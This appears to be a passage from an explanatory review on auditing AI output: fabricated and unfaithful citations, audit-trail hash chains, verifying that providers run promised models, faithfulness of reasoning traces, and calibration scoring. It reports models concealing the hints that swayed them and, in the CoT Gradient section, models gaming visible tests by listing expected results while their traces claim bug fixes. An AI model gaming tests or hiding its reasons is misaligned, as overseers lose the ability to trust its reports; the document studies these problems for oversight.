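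Rao and colleagues describe their figures as conservative, but they count a real page as fabricated if it disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, which pushes the figures up. The tested systems date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are for an earlier generation of models.

Broken links are fairly easy to remove. The researchers gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site blocked automated requests or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged.

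Fabricated references have also reached scholarly papers, where people are supposed to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, looking up each title in two databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, for example when the source is obscure or a program has misread the title. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use, and did not label individual references as fabricated.

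In August 2025 this excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections. In the fourth, SSRN, which holds papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, it was 1.9%. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued. Most of the affected papers had only a few, scattered among real ones, which is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions without looking them all up.

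Existing checks caught few of the fabricated references. Moderators at arXiv, a large server for papers not yet peer reviewed, let through an estimated 78.8% of them. Zhao and colleagues also compared papers on bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, with the versions that journals later published. About 85% of the fabricated references remained.

A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet*, found a similar rise but much lower rates. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The team checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million papers and flagged 4,046, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers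 that shape clinical guidelines*.

These papers had about 39 references each, so Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.27% for biomedical journals would mean one fabricated reference in every nine or ten papers. The difference may come from the methods. Topaz's team had to decide that each particular reference was invented, so they probably missed some. Zhao and colleagues' excess of unmatched references may include some that went unmatched for other reasons.

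### Sources that do not support the claim

A working link can still fail to support the text that cites it. Deep research agents are especially prone to this problem because information passes through several agents before it reaches the reader. In a typical system, searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation recall in three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks, and found 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

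A sentence without full support may still be true. Hirsch and colleagues traced each such sentence to the agent that introduced the error. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were hallucinations, meaning that an agent wrote something its own inputs did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source the agent had used. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. It often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

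The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, so the researchers tried two simple changes to it: telling it not to use information without a citation, and giving it short extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher agents' notes. On 50 tasks, each change raised recall from 64.5% to just under 70%, and the reports stayed as good. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be quite a bit smaller or larger.

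Claims that depend on several documents are harder to cite completely. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that answers correctly but cites only the second document has given incomplete evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych also scored citations on correctly answered questions alone, so that wrong answers would not count as citation errors. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2, one of the 18 models they tested, always cited it. On questions that needed two to four documents, it cited 87% of the required documents, the highest share of any model.

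Models also cite badly when they are given too little of each source. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a model small enough to run on a laptop write cited briefs on 63 research questions, each based on a real paper. When the model got 400 characters of each retrieved source, the sources supported 45% of the claims that cited them. At 1,500 characters they supported 58%, with most of the gain coming between 400 and 800 characters. Chaganti calls this measure faithfulness, although it tests whether the source supports the claim and not whether the model relied on it.

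Longer extracts did not make the model cite more of the papers that the original authors had cited. Its briefs cited about 40% of them at every length, because the search had found fewer than half. When Chaganti supplied those papers directly, the briefs cited about 60% of them, and with 1,500 characters per source the level of support was again 58%. A developer whose system cites sources that don't support its claims can try showing the model more of each source, but if the system misses important sources, the search needs work. The experiment used one small model and an entailment model as the judge, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems.

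### How much text to cite

A citation can point to a whole document, a paragraph or a single sentence. Citing shorter passages saves readers time. Slobodkin and colleagues timed people as they checked whether the cited text supported what a system had written. Checking a summary took 47 seconds when citations pointed to whole documents and 22 seconds when they pointed to short passages. For answers to questions, the times were 59 and 35 seconds.

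For answers to questions, the short passages fully supported 94% of sentences, compared with 88% for whole documents. But for summaries, they fully supported only 80%, compared with 89% for whole documents. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the details missing from a cited passage were often right next to it, so a reader who opened the document could still find them.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how citation length affects models. The researchers divided documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and told four models to cite blocks. The models always saw the whole document, so only the size of the blocks changed. Larger blocks contain more text, so the researchers compared only claims for which a model had cited a similar number of sentences in total.

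Attribution was worst with the smallest blocks and usually best with blocks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. For example, when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cited four to seven sentences for a claim, its combined score for citation precision and recall was 0.51 with single sentences and 0.69 with blocks of four. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed with block size.

Sentences often depend on their neighbours. "It opened in June 1932" supports a claim about the road bridge only if the reader can see from the previous sentence that "it" is the bridge. Citing just one of the two sentences gives incomplete evidence, while citing the paragraph includes both. Very large blocks also include irrelevant text, which Wang and colleagues suggest distracts the model.

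The scoring may exaggerate the advantage of paragraphs. A block counts as a correct citation if any part of it is relevant, and four sentences are more likely than one to include something relevant. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which this rule does not affect, usually falls at the largest block sizes. That is good evidence against very large blocks, but lenient scoring could still account for part of the gain from one sentence to four.

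Neither paper tested whether people check a sentence faster than a paragraph. Slobodkin and colleagues compared short passages with whole documents, and Wang and colleagues did not time anyone. A single well-chosen sentence would surely be quick to check, but when models had to cite individual sentences for claims that drew on 8 to 15 sentences, they cited about nine, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. A reader would have to check nine scattered sentences to find the few that mattered. A system could instead cite a paragraph and highlight the most useful sentence in it.

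### Sources the model did not use

When a model answers from memory and attaches the history page afterwards, the editor can still use the page to check the date. But if the historian later corrects the date on the page from 1932 to 1934, a system that relied on the page will change its answer, while one that relied on memory may keep giving 1932 and citing the page.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the claim and helped cause the system to make it. They consider a citation unfaithful by design if the system adds it after drafting, because the choice of source then plays no part in writing the answer. A model that cites as it writes might do better, so they tested one, Command R+, which Cohere trained to give answers with citations.

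The model first answered each question using five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, pasted the phrase into a document that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. In one case, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added the answer, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model answered correctly again, but now cited the Nixon passage as one of its sources.

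This happened in 12% of cases when the altered document came from an unrelated search. The share was 57% when the document was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for a different statement. The researchers left out cases in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their test doesn't establish this. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model may have taken the name from a genuine source and then also cited the Nixon passage because it contained the same name. A few of the altered documents may also have helped the model, since it still produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases when it received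 only the altered document. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough to produce a citation, at least in this model.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small Llama model for what leads it to add citations. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which meant copying some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, to see whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation.

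The model's internal values for the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect. The question was the same in both runs, but these values depended on whether the word had already appeared in the document. The values at the point where the model gave its answer were not among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss infer that whether the model cites may depend on a shortcut that runs alongside the process of answering, such as detecting that the question and the document name the same country. They studied one small model and mostly questions about a single fact, so larger models may cite differently.

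One partial remedy, suggested by Wallat and colleagues, is to let a model list its own memory as the origin of a claim when it has no source. The editor would then know to look for a document elsewhere. The model would still have to report correctly when it was using its memory, and their experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### Tracing answers to training data

When a model answers from memory, an inspector can search the model's training data for the origin of the answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. The tool works because the institute publishes its training data, and most AI companies don't publish theirs.

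A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document, but not that it did, because the same words may appear in thousands of other documents, or the model may have put them together itself. A matched statement may also be false, since the document may contain the misprint. If the tool finds no match, the model may still have learned the date from training data that worded it differently.

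Influence methods address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how the model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. Retraining the model for every document would be far too expensive, so these methods use an approximation. For a document d, the standard one is

influence of d ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d).

Each ∇ term describes how to adjust the model's parameters to make a text more likely, and H describes how sharply the training error curves as the parameters change. If the adjustments for the document and the answer point in similar directions after correcting for H, training more on the document would make the answer more likely.

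For large models, H is too big to compute exactly, so the result is an estimate built on further approximations. A high score also does not mean the document supports the answer. A history of another bridge could make "1932" more likely just because the model learned from it that towns built many road bridges around that time.

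## Logs and reasoning traces as records for an auditor

A citation gives the guidebook editor a page to check, but it leaves out most of what happened between the question and the answer. If a wrong year reaches the printed book, an investigator may want to know which model was running, what it searched for, who approved the entry and why the model chose that year. Two kinds of record can help. Ordinary software writes a log of what the system does as it runs. The model itself writes a reasoning trace, which purports to explain why.

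Logging software that works properly records the searches that took place. When a model writes "I worked this out from the history page", it is producing likely text, like the rest of its output, and the sentence may or may not describe what determined the answer. Saving a model's reasoning traces in the log establishes only that the model wrote those words.

### What an audit trail stores

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for that customer's income. The bank then needs to know, perhaps months after the conversation, which version of the model the customer used, which instructions and settings it had, which customers had access at the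 time and who had approved that access. In many companies, this information is scattered across development tools, configuration files and emails.

An audit trail is a single chronological record of an AI system's answers and history. For each answer, it can include the time, the model version, the input, the documents the system retrieved and each tool call with its result. Other entries cover the system's history, such as its training data, its test results and every change to its instructions. Ojewale and colleagues record human decisions as separate entries, with the name of the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. If a bank's risk committee had approved a chatbot only for a small trial, an investigator could see whether a particular customer was part of the trial.

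Such a record gives the order of events but not their causes. If complaints begin the day after an engineer changes the chatbot's instructions, the log points to the change as a likely cause, but the bank still has to study the conversations and talk to its staff to confirm it. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that existing software can write these records with little extra programming. They leave the question of how auditors use these records to later research.

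### How a hash chain reveals tampering

The investigator also needs to know whether anyone has edited the log since. The library protects its log with the kind of hash chain that Nian and colleagues describe. A function called SHA-256 calculates the code of each entry from its content and the code of the entry before:

code of entry n = SHA-256(content of entry n, code of entry n − 1).

Here is a log of three entries from the guidebook job, with invented codes cut to four characters:

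| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14. Model version 3.2 receives the editor's question. | START | 5d1e |
| 2 | 09:15. The agent fetches the history page, which gives 1932. | 5d1e | a83c |
| 3 | 09:40. The editor approves 1932 for the page proofs. | a83c | 07f4 |

Suppose someone later changes "1932" to "1934" in entry 2, so that the editor seems to have approved a year the page did not give. An auditor who recalculates the code of entry 2 gets a code other than a83c and knows that the entry has changed. Replacing the stored code as well would not hide the edit, because entry 3 still contains a83c.

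The auditor should also get a copy of the latest code from someone outside the company, since anyone who controls the whole file could recalculate every code in it. One outside copy of 07f4 protects all three entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest submitting codes to an external timestamping service, or having each organisation sign its own entries.

An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since that copy was made, but not that they were true or complete to begin with. For example, if the agent consulted a second page and the software never logged it, the chain will still pass verification.

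### Checking that the promised model ran

The model version in a log is usually the provider's unverified claim, because customers who use a large model over the internet cannot see what runs on the provider's computers. The provider could save money by running a smaller model, or the same model with less precise arithmetic, and still log the promised name. It could also bill for more text than the model wrote, which is hard to notice when the provider charges for a reasoning trace but keeps it hidden.

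Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, describe a way to check without seeing the model:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model it promises to run. The hash ties the provider to that model but reveals nothing about it.
2. As the model answers a request, the provider stores the numbers behind each choice of the next piece of text, and sends the customer a hash of them with the answer.
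3. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Once an answer has arrived, the auditor asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the promised model again at full precision, makes it follow the same choices, and proves how far the stored numbers lie from the ones the promised model gives.

IMMACULATE compares probabilities and allows for small differences, because graphics chips round slightly differently from one run to the next. It measures the distance between two sets of probabilities as half the sum of their absolute differences, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. When Guo and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as promised, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. The share rose to 1.7% when they used 8-bit arithmetic instead of the promised 16-bit, and to 11% when they substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.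 The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed the threshold.

The test often misses a single dishonest answer. It caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model, depending on the model and the questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers made with cheaper arithmetic. But a provider gains little by cheating once, so the auditor can rely on repetition. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once is

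N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000.

Guo and colleagues would allow up to three flagged answers in a day's 3,000 audits to avoid accusing an honest provider. Under that rule, a provider that cheats this often has at least a 30% chance of failing on any one day and less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of passing every day for a month.

The paper reports an overhead of under 1%. Storing and hashing the numbers slowed the four tested models by 0.3% to 1.0%. That figure excludes the proofs, which each take 400 to 900 times as long as answering the original request. For a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 proofs would take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the day's total. A service with one million requests a day would spend more time on the proofs than on answering requests. It could spread the 3,000 audits over 100 days, which would reduce the time spent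 on proofs to between 1% and 3% of its answering time, but a dishonest provider would then go undetected for longer.

The guarantee also assumes that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's requests in advance. The false alarm rate of less than one in 100,000 is an estimate from a statistical model of rare events, because the experiments covered only thousands of requests. Guo and colleagues tested smaller models and lower-precision arithmetic, but for overbilling they offer only a mathematical argument. The abstract describes a method without trusted hardware, but the prototype produced its proofs in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, so an auditor would have to trust the chip's maker. Purely cryptographic proofs would remove that need but would require much more computation.

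### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

The full text of every conversation would help the bank's investigator most but also do the most harm if leaked, since customers tell a mortgage chatbot about their income and debts. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content out of the main log as far as possible. The log can hold a hash or a redacted summary, while the text sits in a separate store that fewer people can open. The bank can use the hash to confirm that a customer's exact copy of a conversation is genuine, but it can't recover the text from the hash if nobody has kept a copy.

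This arrangement also lets the bank erase the stored text after a set period, even though the log itself can't be edited. An auditor can still verify the chain because it contains only the code.

Logs can also expose the people who work with a system to scrutiny. In another of Ojewale and colleagues' scenarios, a hospital finds that doctors who used an AI system to draft their notes were slow to follow up abnormal test results. It would help to know how often they accepted a draft almost unchanged, but a manager could use the same figures to rank the doctors. Ojewale and colleagues want to limit access to logs to legitimate purposes and have the system log each access.

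Trade secrets become a problem when several companies contribute to one system. The developer of the bank's underlying model may refuse to show anyone its training records. It can instead publish a signed reference with the model version, a hash of the model and the number of the relevant entry in its private log. The bank's auditor can confirm that the reference matches the bank's model, and leave inspection of the entry to a regulator with the power to demand it.

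The storage needed depends mainly on how much detail the company keeps. IMMACULATE needs about one kilobyte for each token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A service that gives a billion answers a day, averaging 500 tokens each, would therefore need about 500 terabytes daily. Guo and colleagues call the storage cost insignificant because the provider can delete the data once the deadline for requesting an audit has passed. If it does, an investigator who arrives months later would have no data to check.

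Model versions, settings and approvals take up little space and contain little personal information, and both the bank and the hospital would need them first. A company can keep these records for years and still delete conversations after a few weeks.

### The EU's logging rule

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. According to Ojewale and colleagues, these logs must let regulators verify whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose and legal obligations.

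The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that falls under existing product safety laws. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in amendments that are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

A stand-alone system already on the EU market by the new date has to comply only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. An investigator in 2028 may therefore find that a system from 2026 has no such logs, even though its owner has broken no rule.

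### Valid traces and faithful traces

An auditor can ask whether the reasoning in a trace is sound and whether the model relied on it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid if each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. It distinguishes validity from faithfulness, which concerns what the model relied on.

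A trace can be valid without being faithful. In the earlier example, every step towards 1932 was sound, but the model would have agreed with any year the editor suggested. A trace can also be faithful but not valid, as when a model really does add four years of construction to 1928, gets 1934 and gives that as its answer. This trace is useful to an auditor because it shows where the mistake happened.

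Validity is easier to test than faithfulness, since a program can often check arithmetic, logic or tool calls directly. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see how the model reacts.

### Hints that change the answer

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, for example that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

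*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions covered school and university subjects and graduate-level science. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The share of traces that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

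Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. If the provider hides the trace, or the company's log keeps only the answers, an auditor will miss most of the acknowledgements.

These percentages depend heavily on how the traces are judged. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A search for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The total rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models reviewed the traces the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of all the traces as faithful. The table compares the panel with Claude for each kind of hint.

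| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert or the user favours an answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained information gives the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The grading method reveals an answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% |

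The table omits the results for the word search alone because Young's figures for the separate hints average about 82%, which does not fit the 74.4% reported for all hints together.

Most of the disagreement concerns traces that mention the hint and then set it aside. A typical one includes the professor's suggestion of B, then the chemistry, then a statement that the working also leads to B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude does not, because the trace presents the match with the hint as a coincidence. For hints about an expert's or user's opinion, the panel accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the panel rejected.

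The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the search and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth with the search and panel and third with Claude. Published figures for DeepSeek-R1 are 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude. The figure was 39% in a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which used different instructions and a different version of the model.

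Young considers both readings defensible and has no human judgements to settle it. But every trace in the comparison comes from a case where the model changed its answer to match the hint. A trace in which the model says it reached B independently is therefore probably misleading about the reason, and on that point Claude's stricter reading fits the definition of faithfulness better. The looser reading suits an auditor who only wants a warning. Any mention of the professor gives the auditor something to follow up, which may be enough for monitorability, the extent to which an observer can predict the model's behaviour from what it writes. Under either reading, a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a description of the classifier, and Young recommends reporting a range of scores from at least two classifiers.

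### Altering or removing the trace

Another test changes the trace but not the question. According to Nwadike and colleagues, if a model depends on its steps, changing a step that matters should change the answer in a predictable way. A researcher could edit the bridge trace to say that construction took six years and let the model finish. If the answer changes to 1934, it probably depended at least partly on the trace. If it stays 1932, the year may have come from somewhere else, though the model may also have detected the error and disregarded it.

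In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut reasoning traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes into them. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied widely between tasks, so a model that relies on its trace for arithmetic may not rely on it for a history question.

A model can also rely on its trace and still leave something out of it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, therefore set three requirements. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, they are:

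- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who reads the trace has little doubt about the answer
- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer
- necessity: changing C changes A.

The bridge trace is sufficient, because anyone can get 1932 from it, but it is incomplete, because it leaves out the editor's "it was 1932, wasn't it?", which also predicts the answer. The hint test can show that a trace is incomplete, while altering the trace tests whether it is necessary.

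The two tests can rank models differently. A panel of four leading models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases where the hint changed its answer, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Jia and colleagues also measured how much each model's answer probabilities shifted when it could not see its own trace. The shift was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that it depended less on its trace even though it acknowledged hints more often.

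Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable. They prefer one based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text, which ranked the two models as they expected. But they also describe completeness and necessity as logically independent, so a model could well do better on one and worse on the other. Comparing two models cannot show whether the measure is faulty or the models really differ in this way.

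### Checking whether the answer follows

An auditor can also check whether the answer follows from the written steps, without examining what happened inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, did this for Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained on artificial logic puzzles. A simple puzzle might state that Alice is a cat, that every cat is a mammal and that no mammal is a bird, and ask which of four conclusions follows. The training rewarded the model only for choosing the right conclusion in the required format and did not check its reasoning.

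The researchers gave the trained model 500 new puzzles, four times each, and it answered correctly in 1,768 of the 2,000 attempts. For each correct answer, a program picked out every plain assertion in the trace, such as "Alice is a mammal", and a theorem prover checked whether it followed from the puzzle. The traces had about 50 assertions each, and 94.6% of the assertions were true. In 89.4% of the correct answers, the earlier assertions entailed the conclusion the model chose.

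The remaining 10.6% probably overestimates the share of unsupported answers. The program could not recognise an argument by elimination, in which the model rules out three conclusions and picks the fourth, and it failed traces that skipped an obvious step. However, the audit covered only correct answers, and puzzles with exact rules are among the easiest material to check with a theorem prover, which would suit few traces on a subject such as the history of a bridge.

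This audit measures validity, although Wang and colleagues call it a faithfulness audit. A model could settle on a conclusion first and then write a sound proof of it. Here the trace probably did contribute to the answer, because responses grew from an average of about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 during training, while accuracy rose from 34% to 90%. When the researchers rewarded only the format, or gave rewards at random, responses became shorter and accuracy hardly changed.

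They also trained a copy of the model to imitate correct proofs. This training method made its reasoning on the puzzles more consistent, with answers following from its earlier assertions 97.7% of the time, but its average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49% to 24%. The score of the copy trained only on right answers rose to 56%.

### Training for more faithful traces

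Reinforcement learning can make traces less faithful, because it rewards whatever leads to a high score, whether or not the trace mentions it. Jia and colleagues tried several changes to the training process, and a method they call CoT Gradient (CoT stands for chain of thought) gave the most consistent results.

Ordinary reinforcement learning calculates its adjustments to the model's parameters from every position in the text, including the prompt and the final answer, so the model can learn a direct route from one to the other. CoT Gradient leaves the answers and scores as they are but calculates the adjustments only from positions in the trace. For a layer of the model with inputs X, weights W and a constant b, the output becomes

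Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b.

Here m is 1 at positions in the trace and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ means multiplying position by position, and sg means treating the weights as fixed. The output stays the same, but only the trace can change the weights. No judge reads or scores the trace, so the model gets no direct reward for writing one that merely looks good.

Jia and colleagues first tested CoT Gradient on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter model learned to follow the hint but seldom mentioned it. With CoT Gradient, the model mentioned the hint much more often and also did better on problems where the hint was wrong.

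In a second experiment, larger models had to repair faulty programs and could see the tests their repairs had to pass. With every training method, they learned to write programs that listed the expected results. These programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but the four-billion-parameter model's pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, the traces almost never showed this method and described fixing bugs instead. After training with CoT Gradient, the list of results usually already appeared in the trace. An auditor could then spot a bad repair by reading the trace, but the training did not make the repairs any better.

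The method also worked on a kind of hint not used in training. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary mathematics problems was as accurate with CoT Gradient as without it. When the researchers later added wrong hints, both versions followed them about equally often. The version trained with CoT Gradient mentioned the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, while the other version did so less often as training went on.

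On this evidence, the gain in faithfulness did not reduce accuracy, though only the mathematics experiment compared accuracy on normal problems. The method needs extra computation and memory, which grow in proportion to the length of the text. Jia and colleagues do not give the added training time. Two of their alternatives block the direct route from prompt to answer inside the model, but the resources these need grow with the square of the length, which made them impractical for the seven-billion-parameter model. CoT Gradient also makes the training software more complicated, and nobody yet knows how it behaves in the largest models or on long tasks with many tool calls, where an auditor would most need a faithful trace.

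## Producing and measuring calibrated confidence

An audit log can help an investigator find out how a wrong year reached the printed guidebook. Before printing, the editor has only the system's answer and its stated confidence of 80%. The weight that figure deserves depends on how it was produced and how often the system is right when it gives similar figures.

### Where the percentage comes from

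A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives one measure of confidence. If the model assigns "19" a probability of 0.95 and then "32" a probability of 0.80, its confidence in "1932" is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. This measure also depends on wording, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to one year may still split it between "in 1932" and "during 1932", which lowers the probability of each phrase.

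Reasoning traces distort this measure because once a model has written "so the bridge must have opened in 1932", it will almost certainly repeat that year as its final answer, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to compare token probabilities with models' stated percentages.

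A developer can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If 14 of 20 attempts give 1932, the confidence is 70%. A program can treat "in 1932" and "during 1932" as the same answer, so wording matters less. But the developer pays for 20 answers instead of one, and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) notes that the estimate can change with the design of the prompts. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a misprinted year will give it in all 20 attempts, and its confidence will be measured as 100%.

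The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This takes one call and gives the editor a figure that needs no explanation. However, the model produces the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and the numbers seem to reflect human habits such as rounding. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from models trained to reason at length.

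Models also express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Such answers are hard to score because somebody has to decide what percentage "probably" stands for. Michael and colleagues had no rule for them, so they left out the 54 they received.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

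ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

Here N is the number of answers, and group m has nₘ answers, accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ. The Brier score needs no groups. For an answer with confidence q, let o be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = average of (q − o)².

Lower is better for both. Suppose the editor's system answers ten questions, five at 90% and five at 60%, and gets three right in each group. The answers at 60% are perfectly calibrated, while those at 90% are 30 points too confident:

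ECE = 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

Brier score = (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.285.

If the system had given 60% confidence for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.24. Both scores would improve, but the editor still couldn't tell which four answers were wrong.

That requires discrimination, which researchers usually measure with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to ten answers, six of which are right.

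| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers (three right), 60% for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five answers (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% for the six right answers, 95% for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The system that gives only 99% and 95% has the worst calibration, but it would be the most useful to an editor who knew its record. The editor could print every answer given at 99% and check every answer given at 95%. A developer with enough past results could correct the percentages automatically, but no such correction can help a system that gives 60% for every answer.

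The Brier score reflects both properties. If all the answers in a group have the same confidence, it equals

Σ (nₘ / N)(confₘ − accₘ)² − Σ (nₘ / N)(accₘ − acc)² + acc(1 − acc),

where acc is the overall accuracy. Miscalibration increases the first sum and so makes the score worse. Discrimination increases the second, which the formula subtracts. The last part depends only on accuracy and is 0.24 for all four systems. The system that gives 80% and 40% gains 0.04 from discrimination and loses nothing to miscalibration, so it scores 0.20.

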